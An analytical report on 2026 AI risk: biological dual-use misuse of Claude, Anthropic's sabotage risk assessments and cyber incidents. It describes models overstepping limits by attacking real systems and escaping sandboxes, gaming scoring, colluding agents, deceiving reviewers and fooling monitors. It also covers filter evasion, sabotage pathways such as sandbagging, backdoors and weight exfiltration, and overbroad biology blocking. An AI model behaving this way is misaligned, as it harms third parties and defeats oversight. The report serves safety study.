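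| How orthopoxviruses, which include smallpox, evade immunity | A customer of a reseller | A proposal for a state-associated laboratory, with a focus on weakening the virus | Opus 5 drafted the whole proposal in about an hour |
| A catalogue of animal venoms and a system for improving toxins | A researcher in a state-supported programme | Painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, according to the researcher | Filters mostly did not intervene |
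| Redesigning toxins on a computer | A researcher in a national programme | Mostly described as medical, but with deliberately vague progress reports | Filters mostly did not intervene |

Anthropic concluded that researchers connected with "state actors of concern" regularly get around its access rules to do dual-use work, often knowing that the work could be misused. The people in these cases were working scientists, and Anthropic withheld the names of their institutions and countries to protect them. It did not claim that any of them intended harm, or that Claude was helping to bring about an imminent attack.

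The cases show much more clearly that people got around Anthropic's access restrictions than why they did so. All five involved people in places where Anthropic does not offer its models. Scientists there have to get around the rules to use Claude even for a cancer study, so hiding their location is weak evidence of a weapons programme. Work at a military institute is somewhat more suspicious, although armies also develop vaccines. The vague progress reports are harder to explain innocently, but the researcher might have been protecting an unpublished discovery or trying to avoid the filters.

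Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity connected with institutions in adversarial states. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential. This suggests that the five cases are not isolated, but it does not show whether any of the research belongs to a weapons programme.

Anthropic named no outside experts who had reviewed the biology cases, and with so many details withheld, other scientists cannot easily review them now. It did share findings from the chikungunya case with governments and the other AI companies affected. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story published by WDBO, quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, on a broader problem than the biology cases. He said it was uncomfortable for companies to make "value judgments at societal scale" without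 democratic oversight. His concern applies here because Anthropic is deciding which of the world's virologists may use its models.

### Why filters for novices missed the work

Anthropic had trained its filters to recognise what a novice would need to recreate a known weapon, because its earlier models could do little to help an expert. The toxin projects passed through filters that were working as intended, because most involved new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. The orthopoxvirus proposal passed because it was about weakening a virus, although knowing which gene makes a virus dangerous is equally useful to someone who wants to keep or strengthen that effect.

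The filters worked better with bird flu and chikungunya. They forced the bird flu researcher onto Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic thinks provided mostly clerical help. On the chikungunya platform, they blocked the original proposal, but the developer responded by sending sensitive questions to a competitor's more permissive model and wrote a test that failed if such a question reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developer described it as a way to deal with unnecessary refusals. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator returned within days.

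A filter can therefore work perfectly and still do little about the total risk. It reduces Anthropic's own contribution, but the researchers can get similar help elsewhere, perhaps from a company that doesn't monitor their work. The filter slows the research down if the rival model is much weaker, but if that model is about as good, the main effect is that Anthropic can no longer see the project.

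Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its strongest biological capabilities only to users it has vetted. It also wants to keep enough data to notice misuse. The chikungunya platform avoided having its data kept by using a service that stores none. Vetting handles ambiguous research better than reading each question in isolation, because an institution's history and funding are better evidence of its purpose. It would work less well against a programme like Biopreparat, where most of the applicants would have been real scientists who honestly described their work as defensive. To keep such a programme out, a developer might have to exclude whole institutions or countries, including everyone there who is working on a cure. Vetting would also not stop an outsider from misusing the results after they are published.

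### The cost of blocking biology

In February, Anthropic was unsure whether broad restrictions on biology were worthwhile, because it thought that blocking everything relevant to novel weapons could slow beneficial research so much that society would be worse off. It still released Fable 5 with very broad restrictions. When the filters detected a biological question, they passed it to Opus 5, a less capable model, even if the question was almost certainly harmless.

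Anthropic said it had chosen to frustrate these users because the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. On 7 August it announced more precise filters, which in its tests cut the number of biological questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%. The change mainly helped students, doctors and patients trying to understand their symptoms. Questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development, so the people most affected by the original restrictions benefited least.

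Legitimate medical research often looks dangerous. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from studying the parts of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure collapse. Anthropic now has a verification programme that gives life scientists access to some of its models with looser restrictions on biology, but a small laboratory in a country Anthropic does not serve would presumably not qualify.

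Sending blocked questions to Opus 5 also provides only partial protection, because Opus 5 drafted the orthopoxvirus proposal, including the hypothesis and the experimental design, in an hour. Researchers lose the extra ability of Fable 5, which may be considerable, but they still have a capable assistant.

In principle, we could judge whether the restrictions are worthwhile by comparing expected damage with and without them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they delay new treatments enough that 1,000 more people die each year. They would be justified if they reduced the annual chance of a pandemic that kills 100 million people by more than 1 in 100,000. Nobody knows the actual number of deaths from delays or the actual reduction in pandemic risk. The 85% figure counts diverted questions, not the experiments that researchers postponed or abandoned.

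Scientists disagreed about dangerous research long before chatbots existed. In 2014, a group called the Cambridge Working Group argued that researchers should curtail experiments that create potential pandemic viruses until someone had credibly assessed the risks and benefits. Another group, Scientists for Science, replied that laboratories could do such work safely and that it was essential for understanding disease. In 2024, more than 90 scientists who use AI to design proteins signed a statement that the benefits of their current tools far outweighed the potential for harm. They promised to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders for dangerous sequences. Screening applies when a scientist orders the DNA to make a design, so it doesn't limit the questions scientists can ask. But it works best for sequences that resemble known threats, and those of a new agent might not.

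### How governments handle the same problem

Governments, like AI developers, have no way to determine the intent behind biological research, though they have faced the problem for decades. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The rule depends largely on purpose, but the treaty has no formal system for verifying it.

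Rules on research mostly concern what an experiment could produce. By 2011, two groups of scientists had made versions of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. The experiments were already finished, so the only decision left was who could read about them. A US advisory board first recommended that journals leave out the details, then changed its mind after seeing revised papers, and both papers appeared in 2012. The Dutch government required the group in the Netherlands to get an export licence before publication.

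A 2012 US policy moved the decision earlier. It covered federally funded research with 15 dangerous agents and toxins if the work involved any of seven kinds of experiment, such as making an agent more harmful or helping it resist treatment. Funding agencies had to review the research and agree with the institutions on a plan to reduce its risks. A second policy, which took effect in 2015, required the institutions to review it as well. A 2024 policy widened the list of agents and added stricter oversight for pathogens that could cause a pandemic. On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. He also ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous research that makes pathogens more harmful.

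A list of agents and experiments is clear enough for a scientist to follow, but like a filter for known weapons, it might miss new threats such as the toxins in Anthropic's cases. Funding rules also have little effect on private companies and none on a foreign weapons programme.

Reviewers have a large advantage over an AI developer because they see the whole project. They know who will do the work, where, with what materials and for what stated reason, and they can ask for changes before it starts. A developer may see only a few questions, some of them through a reseller that hides who is asking. The developer could partly make up for this by requiring proof of institutional review before giving a scientist access to its best models. This would work reasonably well where the reviewers are independent, but a government with a secret weapons programme could approve its own research.

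## Misaligned models inside the organisations that use them

An AI developer sees only fragments of the biological research that outside users do with its models. It can see much more of what the models do inside the company, where they write code, prepare training data and help run safety experiments. But if one of those models is misaligned, it may have produced some of the evidence the developer relies on.

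Anthropic is concerned that a model trusted with important work in an AI company or a government could tamper with that work and make a later catastrophe more likely. Suppose a company asks a model to test whether a new training method stops other models from deceiving people. The method doesn't work, but the model alters the results so that it seems to. Nobody is hurt at the time, but the company then uses the method on a far more powerful successor and trusts that successor too much, and the successor causes the catastrophe.

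### From a future commitment to a threat model

Until late 2025, Anthropic addressed misalignment in its safety policy mainly by promising to write an account of the risks once a model passed a threshold that none had yet reached. Bowman and colleagues knew of no developer that had published such a document, so they wrote one about Claude Opus 4 for practice and released it in October 2025.

The risk report focuses on sabotage because, unlike a model's tendency to make up facts, sabotage poses new dangers as models improve and is hard to respond to without preparation. It is called a risk report instead of a safety case because it describes how much risk there was, and does not argue that the risk was below a limit set in advance.

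*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes six months of work that drew on information from hundreds of people. Safety researchers had expected such a case to rest on one of three arguments: that the model is incapable of serious harm, that it has no inclination to cause any, or that the company's controls would stop it. Bowman found relying on one argument inadequate for current models, which could already do "a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them. The pilot therefore combined partial versions of the arguments. The team was moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. They did not think this was enough alone, so they also examined each likely route to harm.

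Anthropic has reorganised the argument in each assessment since then.

| Assessment | Main models | Pathways | How Anthropic organised the argument | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 | 9 | The model's abilities, its behaviour and the safeguards around it, then each pathway | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 8 | Experience with earlier models, alignment tests, and reasons to think the model could not undermine those tests | Very low but not negligible |
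| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 6 | The chance that the model attempts something harmful, then the chance that it succeeds | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and "Model 2" | 8 | A sum of three kinds of misalignment, each a product of three factors | Low |

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Model 2 is slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5 and that Anthropic does not plan to release it. This threat model still covers Model 2, because a model can sabotage its developer without being released. Anthropic now formally reviews a new model before using it widely inside the company, and it gave Model 2 a limited internal trial first.

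In its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far but rated it riskier than its predecessors. The model was more capable, and people let it work with less supervision, so its lapses, though rarer, could do more damage. Anthropic also found errors in its safety processes. It thought these errors mattered little for this model but showed that the processes would not be rigorous enough for more capable ones.

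Anthropic added that it saw an achievable path to significant improvement. Three days later it clarified that this applied to the kinds of failure it had found in Mythos Preview, not to every alignment risk future models might pose.

### Eight pathways in four pairs

The eight pathways in the August report fall into four pairs.

| Pair | First pathway | Second pathway | How it makes a later catastrophe more likely |
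|---|---|---|---|
| Spoiling safety research | Sandbagging, or deliberately working below its ability, across many safety projects | Undermining particular projects | The company lacks a safeguard it needs, or trusts one that does not work |
| Helping later models | Hiding backdoors in code for a future misaligned model to use | Poisoning the data that will train future models | A more capable model inherits hidden access or bad goals |
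| Escaping control | Copying its own weights out of the company and running elsewhere | Running inside the company without authorisation, over a long period | The model can go on acting where nobody oversees it |
| Harming other organisations | Undermining research at other well-resourced AI developers | Undermining decisions in major governments | Another powerful institution builds something unsafe or makes a disastrous choice |

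In April, Anthropic left out the last pair because only a small set of outside customers could use Mythos Preview. The list grew again after June, when the company released Fable 5 to the general public. Anthropic said this release had created new ways for harm to arise.

Most of these acts would do little direct damage. Even a model that escaped would have to do something else to cause a catastrophe. The first two pairs would lead to catastrophe even less directly, because the outcome depends on a later model and on the people who decide how to use it. They resemble the dual-use research pathway, except that the first step is misconduct, so a developer at least knows what to look for.

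### How to count harm that comes later

In a footnote to its February report, Anthropic counted a 50% rise in the odds of a catastrophe as about half that catastrophe's expected harm. The general formula is:

expected harm of sabotage = chance of sabotage × proportional rise in the odds × expected harm of the catastrophe

The footnote assumes that the sabotage happens. Anthropic used the 50% figure to indicate which versions of the threat deserved priority, not to estimate what current models could do. The increase is proportional, so the same sabotage adds more risk in a more dangerous world. It adds 5 percentage points if the chance of catastrophe would otherwise be 10%, but only 0.05 points if the chance would otherwise be 0.1%. Two people who agree about how a model behaves can therefore differ by a factor of 100 on the expected harm of its sabotage if they disagree about how dangerous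 later AI systems will be.

The footnote compared sabotage with the catastrophes that might follow from automated research. If an analyst's estimate for automated research already includes catastrophes that earlier sabotage helped cause, adding a separate estimate for sabotage would count the same harm twice.

### The argument in August

Anthropic's August report defines misalignment as a property of a single computation inside a model. A computation is misaligned if it can influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution (the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave). The computation doesn't have to be observable, so a model that schemes without writing anything down is misaligned even if its answer looks harmless. Mowshowitz likes this definition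 but would add that the person must find the computation unjustified on reflection, since breaking a rule is sometimes right.

Anthropic first divides the total risk into three parts: misalignment that arises naturally and does harm through the eight pathways, misalignment that arises naturally and does harm in some other way, and misalignment that a person or an AI system deliberately creates. It argues that the second and third parts are low, then concentrates on the first, which it divides again:

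- Known misalignment is any kind that Anthropic has reason to think its models have.
- Unknown pervasive misalignment would appear across a broad range of situations, so training or testing should normally reveal it.
- Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in narrow circumstances that tests could plausibly miss. For example, a model might behave well until someone puts it in charge of training its successor.

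For each kind, the risk is a product of three factors:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of that harm not mitigated

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Fraction not mitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low when combined with harm | Low when combined with probability | Low |

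Mowshowitz points out that these equations are true by definition and is not sure they help, because nobody can measure the terms. They do make it easier to see which factor each piece of evidence affects. For instance, a test that finds no bad behaviour affects the first, and a better monitoring system affects the third.

Known misalignment has a high probability because Anthropic has already seen it. Mythos Preview sometimes got past obstacles by taking actions it should not have taken, and earlier versions of it occasionally hid what they had done. Anthropic argues that the expected harm is low because the models were trying to finish their tasks and showed no sign of a hidden purpose. It reported similar behaviour in Mythos 5.1, which sometimes overstated what a user had authorised. According to that model's *System Card* (2026), such cases made up less than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic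 monitored.

Anthropic considers unknown pervasive misalignment very unlikely for several reasons. It saw no such misalignment in its earlier models, which it trained in similar ways. When its researchers deliberately trained misaligned models, the bad behaviour was easy to notice, and small changes to the normal training process did not readily produce it. Anthropic also thinks it unlikely that a model would behave well throughout training and then misbehave widely in use. It believes its alignment tests are sound even though models can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

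The case against context-dependent misalignment relies on the same reasons, but they are weaker because rare behaviour is easier to miss. Anthropic adds that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models are not capable enough. Mowshowitz doubts that the distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment is very reassuring. A model might misbehave only when it is confident nobody is testing it, or when it has a great deal to gain, and in either case it would misbehave when the stakes were highest. Anthropic wrote in April that rare misaligned tendencies could coincide with good opportunities for damage, but that it expected this to happen only rarely.

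The third factor depends on Anthropic's safeguards. Automated systems examine records of what models do inside the company, and people review the most worrying cases. Other measures restrict what models can access and check the code they write. Anthropic argues that a model would probably need several attempts to do serious harm, and that the company would notice at least one and could then act. As a hypothetical example, if each attempt had a 30% chance of detection and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would give the company a 97% chance of noticing at least one.

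Anthropic is less confident that it could mitigate pervasive misalignment it did not know about, and Mowshowitz thinks it should be even less confident. If a model were misaligned across most of its work without the company knowing, the company's detection methods would already have failed, so it would be strange to rely on them to limit the damage.

### What fails if models can hide

Most of this argument depends on one premise, which Anthropic calls Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. These are abilities to deliberately undermine the methods people use to evaluate and control models. The evidence comes from tests in which models did poorly at reasoning without writing down their steps, keeping secrets, disguising their actions and choosing the right moment to misbehave.

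Without this premise, the absence of bad behaviour is much weaker evidence. Earlier models might have hidden their goals too, so their good record would be little guide to the next model. A misaligned model could pass the alignment tests. Repeated attempts at sabotage would no longer be independent chances to detect it, because the model could act only when it expected to go unnoticed. Even known misalignment might be worse than it looks, since the minor offences that Anthropic has seen could be the ones the model did not try to hide. The company acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did, and that it may have misjudged how well its models can hide things.

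The three-factor formula can make this dependence easy to overlook. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that pervasive misalignment has a 0.1% chance of occurring, would add 5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and would cause harm of which 40% gets past the safeguards. The added risk is 1 in 50,000. Now suppose that models are good at hiding misalignment, so the probability is really 1% and 80% of the harm gets through. The added risk becomes 1 in 2,500, 20 times higher. A reader who treated the factors as independent could miss that a single mistake about how well models hide misalignment changes both the probability and the share of harm that gets through.

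Some evidence would hold even if the trained model were behaving dishonestly. Before training a model, Anthropic looks for tasks that might reward it for seeking power. In April it reported that no tasks had scored highly on this check and that a manual review of the highest scorers found nothing concerning. This evidence concerns the tasks rather than the trained model's behaviour, but it still depends partly on the honesty of the Claude model that does much of the checking. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it says or does, although Anthropic described its work of this kind on recent models as limited.

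Checking the tasks also covers only some of the ways a model could become misaligned. Anthropic's April list includes bad behaviour that a model learns from the text used in the first stage of training and never loses. The company thinks this is why Claude models attempted blackmail in some tests. A model might also learn the wrong lesson from many examples that each look harmless, or behave well during training to hide its aims.

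That last possibility is especially difficult for an argument based on past experience. Anthropic acknowledged in April that a model could decide it cannot risk getting caught and do nothing suspicious for months, even after its public release. The company considered it very unlikely that Opus 4.6 or any weaker model had adopted this strategy without earlier failures that would have given warning. Mowshowitz expects a tipping point, arguing that a model clever enough to see why sabotage would probably fail may refrain until it is capable enough to succeed. If he is right, a long period of good behaviour could come from either a trustworthy model or one waiting until its sabotage would succeed.

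Claim 1 may also become less true as models improve. In September, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at completing secret side tasks without detection and at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Anthropic considered this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Its monitoring found no overtly malicious actions or long-term deception by Mythos 5.1, but Claim 1 is about models' ability to hide such behaviour, so the test results still bear directly on it.

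### The outside reviews

For the pilot, Anthropic obtained one review from an internal team that tries to find faults in its alignment work and another from METR, the nonprofit evaluator. Both teams saw non-public evidence. They agreed with the rating but doubted parts of the argument. Bowman and colleagues accepted most of the criticism and published the report without waiting for everyone to agree. The exercise also led Anthropic to change its training so that a model's written reasoning would better reflect how it reached an answer.

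METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was the first in a series of reviews. METR reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 twice because Anthropic revised it between February and March 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the March version generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. METR had already agreed with the report's rating but had found some of the supporting claims weak.

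A reviewer can agree that the risk from today's models is very low for reasons of its own, such as the models' limited abilities, and still find the developer's argument unconvincing, so this agreement does not imply approval of the whole method. METR also concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the "very low" rating for automated research, partly because the argument left out the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

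All of these reviews concern one company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a broader pilot assessment of the risk from misaligned agents used inside AI developers, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. An outside body that studies several developers can compare their practices, which no developer can do from its own records.

### Is a list of eight enough?

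Anthropic claims in the August report that its threat modelling is sufficient. It says it has thought carefully about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe and, for each of the eight pathways, has good reason to think either that the pathway is unlikely or that Anthropic would detect and stop the harm in time.

Mowshowitz considers the list useful but objects that ruling out eight dangers does not rule out the rest. He compares it to testing a model on questions that its developers have already studied. Anthropic designed its defences with these eight pathways in mind, so their success against them may not indicate how well they would work against an unforeseen one. The number of pathways has also gone from nine to eight to six and back to eight, which shows that the list depends on judgment and on circumstances, such as who could use the models.

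Anthropic has a partial reply. In April it called its pathways "sufficiently representative" of the risks, which is weaker than claiming that they are complete. Much of its evidence is also not specific to any pathway. A model with no tendency to pursue harmful aims is unlikely to pursue them in a ninth way that nobody has listed. Safeguards depend more on the list, because a company has to decide what to look for. The objection is therefore stronger against Anthropic's claim that it would stop the harm than against its claim that its models would not attempt it.

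Mowshowitz makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's treatment of deliberately created misalignment. The company argues that a capable backdoor would be hard to insert without detection, and that few people would want to cause a catastrophe. He replies that someone could corrupt a model for a much smaller purpose and cause a disaster by accident.

### Harm from carelessness

Anthropic's February definition of sabotage covered innocent mistakes, but the April update and the August report exclude them. Sloppy code is therefore outside this threat model, even if it disables an important safeguard.

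Mowshowitz thinks this leaves out one of the most likely routes to disaster. He sees mostly incidental harm in the events that led to OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, including damage to the training process, and little that resembles a villain carrying out a plan. He also cites AI safety researcher Nate Soares's point that a model with no bad aims could carelessly start other agents or train a new model that turns out to be misaligned. Anthropic's definition would count the new model's behaviour but not the first model's carelessness.

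In April, Anthropic said that its threat model covers harmful side effects of a misaligned action, even if the model did not intend them. This includes an agent that knowingly breaks a rule to finish a task and accidentally corrupts a safety experiment, but excludes one that corrupts the experiment through a simple error.

It is reasonable to treat honest mistakes and deliberate sabotage separately. Mistakes are usually easier to find, because the model is not trying to hide them, and better testing or a more capable model may fix them, whereas greater capability might make sabotage worse. Google DeepMind's Shah and colleagues likewise left mistakes to ordinary safety engineering. But that engineering depends on people having time to check the work. As a company hands more of its research to models, it may check less of it, and an undetected error in a safety experiment would mislead the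 company as badly as a deliberate lie. Anthropic could keep its definition of misalignment and assess undetected mistakes under a separate heading.

### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic raised its rating in August because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain of its argument. It had not concluded that its models were pursuing dangerous goals.

Uncertainty alone can justify a higher rating. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk is 1 in 100,000 if Anthropic's argument is sound and 1 in 1,000 if it is not. A company that is 95% confident in the argument should estimate the overall risk at about 1 in 17,000. If an unexpected incident reduces its confidence to 80%, the estimate rises to about 1 in 4,800, although the argument has not changed. Most of the risk in both estimates comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Surprises in a different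 kind of test can therefore matter a great deal, even if none of the eight pathways describes them.

Mowshowitz thinks the earlier rating of "very low" was hard to defend on Anthropic's own terms, because the company rates the risk from deliberately created misalignment as low and the total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts. He is inclined to call the total medium, although he agrees that a near-term catastrophe is unlikely. Anthropic had also used the terms loosely before August, when it announced that the rating had risen to low. When it released Fable 5 in June, it had already said its assessment "remains that risk is low".

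## Cyberattacks: people using models, and models acting unasked

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August 2026 because models had misbehaved in cybersecurity tests, although cyberattacks are not on its list of priority threats. Hacking is useful for comparing direct misuse with models acting unasked because both have already happened. People have used models to break into computers, and models have broken into computers that nobody told them to attack.

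### Attacks that people directed

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to try to spy on about 30 organisations. People chose the targets and made a few key decisions during each attack, but Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. Only a small number of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported public information as secrets it had found. AI Magazine (2026) contrasted the campaign with earlier ones in which people did most of the directing and AI mainly gave advice.

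By September 2026, this way of working had spread to every kind of attacker that Anthropic investigated, from state spies to lone activists. In most of the operations in the company's threat report, the model carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what it stole.

| Who directed the model | What it did with little supervision | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
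| A Russian-speaking espionage group | Ran much of the operation and kept the group's tools working after defenders detected them | Targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took over 300,000 identity records from a North African agency |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Did nearly all the work in one large theft | Took data belonging to about 200 customers of a software company |
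| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Searched for unknown software flaws while its operators were away | Targeted about 50 organisations and took records of students and citizens |
| A French-speaking political activist | Managed other agents that looked for weaknesses and checked each other's findings | Took about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions |
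| A Russian-speaking criminal | Tested websites for weaknesses and exploited them | Attacked about 30 AI companies in four days but failed to reach an unreleased Claude model |

Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. It reached a similar conclusion from 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how well they coordinate AI systems, not in how much technical skill they have. Anthropic included only accounts for which it had enough detail, so the sample may not be typical of all the accounts it banned.

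These cases are good evidence of what people do with models but weaker evidence of uplift, because nobody knows what the same attackers would have achieved without AI. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, and Russian spies were spying on Ukraine before they used Claude. The activist's case is more persuasive evidence of uplift, because one person kept up a campaign against political parties, media and think tanks for a month, but Anthropic doesn't say how skilled that person already was.

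The cases may also understate what is possible, because they all involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its more capable Mythos models. None of the effects Anthropic describes comes close to mass death or lasting damage to society.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had given them a cybersecurity test, and nobody had told them to attack a real company. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible.

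METR published the findings of its investigation in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

This aim was narrow and far from a plan to seize power, but nobody at OpenAI intended it, so it still counts as misalignment. Mowshowitz likewise calls the incident "misalignment in a high-stakes setting". The agents also chose whom to attack, a decision that people had kept for themselves in the espionage campaign.

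OpenAI's containment failed too, because the agents could communicate with each other and reach the internet. The changes OpenAI made in August addressed both problems.

### Breaches during tests of other models

The events at OpenAI prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems, and in September it added a fourth that its first search had missed.

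| Model | What it did | How it treated the evidence that its targets were real |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept insisting that it was in a simulation |
| An internal research model | Broke into systems that had nothing to do with the test | Decided that it was using a copy of the whole internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
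| Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a company's user data and deleted records | Accepted that the company was real but assumed it was part of the test |
| An early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |

In each test, Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but because of a configuration error, it did. It was also not told which systems it was allowed to attack. The same outside partner built all four tests, and Anthropic ran them without its usual cyber safeguards, as is standard when a developer measures what a model can do.

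Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including many from outside cybersecurity, and found no other case as serious. This is useful evidence about how common such breaches are, but Anthropic was searching for signs of internet access and would not have found other kinds of misbehaviour. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and confidential information.

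The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience in late July. According to the security blog ai.rud.is, the institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs the models acted against real targets on the internet without being told to. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent picked the wrong public software project and tried to plant malicious code in it, which involved deceiving the people who reviewed changes to the project.

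The institute had turned off the models' normal safeguards and deliberately given them internet access. A configuration error can explain why models could reach real targets in Anthropic's four incidents, but not in this case.

### Misalignment, faulty containment or both?

In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as "closer to operational failures". The models had repeatedly written that the internet around them was simulated, and Anthropic took these statements as evidence of what the models believed. In September, the company said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

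Anthropic now thinks the incidents involved two kinds of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing a task even though this could cause harm. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both before.

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers restarted the model from points in the original record after changing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made it more likely to mention possible harm, but it usually went ahead anyway and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If it had made an honest mistake, the clearer signs should have made it stop. Other copies of the model, which saw the same evidence without the earlier steps, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

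The other cases are less clear. Opus 4.7 treated the attack as authorised because the real company had the same name as the fictional one and was reachable from the test network. It was much less likely to proceed when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model did stop, which counts somewhat in its favour, but it stopped in only about 5% of reruns from that point. Anthropic acknowledges that the original outcome may have been lucky.

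Anthropic also believes, probably rightly, that none of the four incidents would have happened if its partner had isolated the tests properly. But faulty isolation explains only how the models reached the internet, not why they attacked what they found there. When researchers put Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, neither went ahead on the next turn, whereas Mythos 5 did about three-quarters of the time. Either better isolation or a more cautious model could have prevented the harm, so the incidents count as both misalignment and faulty containment.

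These incidents are not evidence that the models had secret plans. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no attempt to hide evidence and no coordination between copies of Claude. The Hugging Face incident did involve coordination, and in the UK institute's worst run an agent tried to deceive people outside the test.

### How far the behaviour might extend

Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use, when nobody asks them to attack anything. Its follow-up tests partly support this.

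In one set of 150 simulated runs, researchers gave models a hacking exercise that they could not solve within the rules. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. These figures probably exaggerate the danger, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model also wrote, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake.

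A second set of tests is more worrying because it involved ordinary software work. The models could finish these tasks only by leaving the restricted environment they were running in. Mythos 5 tried to leave in 59% of runs. Anthropic calls it the model most likely to do so, but its own chart shows 70% for the older Sonnet 4.6. So models tried to cross boundaries outside hacking exercises too, and more than one model did it. Mythos 5.1 never tried, which suggests that training can greatly reduce the problem, at least in tests like these.

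Anthropic found no single cause, but one of its own decisions probably contributed. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 on tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not succeed, and another version without those tasks. Staff found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic's tests at the time had shown that this version was only slightly less aligned. The company now calls removing the tasks a mistake.

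Training may also help explain what happened at OpenAI. Anthropic recreated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, and none of its released models carried it out. Researchers also trained a version of Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in how tasks are scored, and it carried out the attack in 38% of runs. This fits METR's finding that OpenAI's agents were interested in the scoring, although a test of Anthropic's model cannot establish why OpenAI's agents misbehaved.

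A model's biased reasoning can also make a safeguard fail. Anthropic tested whether the system that reviews its internal records would have caught the incidents. The system flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat them as having no real consequences. When researchers removed that reasoning, the rate rose to about 50%. This weakens Anthropic's argument that it would notice at least one of a misaligned model's attempts, because the same kind of reasoning could mislead the reviewing system every time.

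Newer monitors, which can stop a model immediately, reliably caught the behaviour. But Anthropic built them after the incidents, so their success on these cases is weaker evidence that they would catch something unfamiliar. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had not noticed any of the breaches until it went looking. He wants developers to assume that a capable model can escape its test environment, and to treat any attempt to escape as itself a critical failure.

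### Why OpenAI tracks cyber capability

OpenAI tracks cyber capability because it judges that the risk passes its five tests. Under the 2025 framework, a model reaches the High threshold if it removes a bottleneck on how many attacks people can carry out, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

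These thresholds describe what a model can do, regardless of who decides to do it. A model that can attack a power company without help is dangerous whether a criminal directs it or it chooses the target itself.

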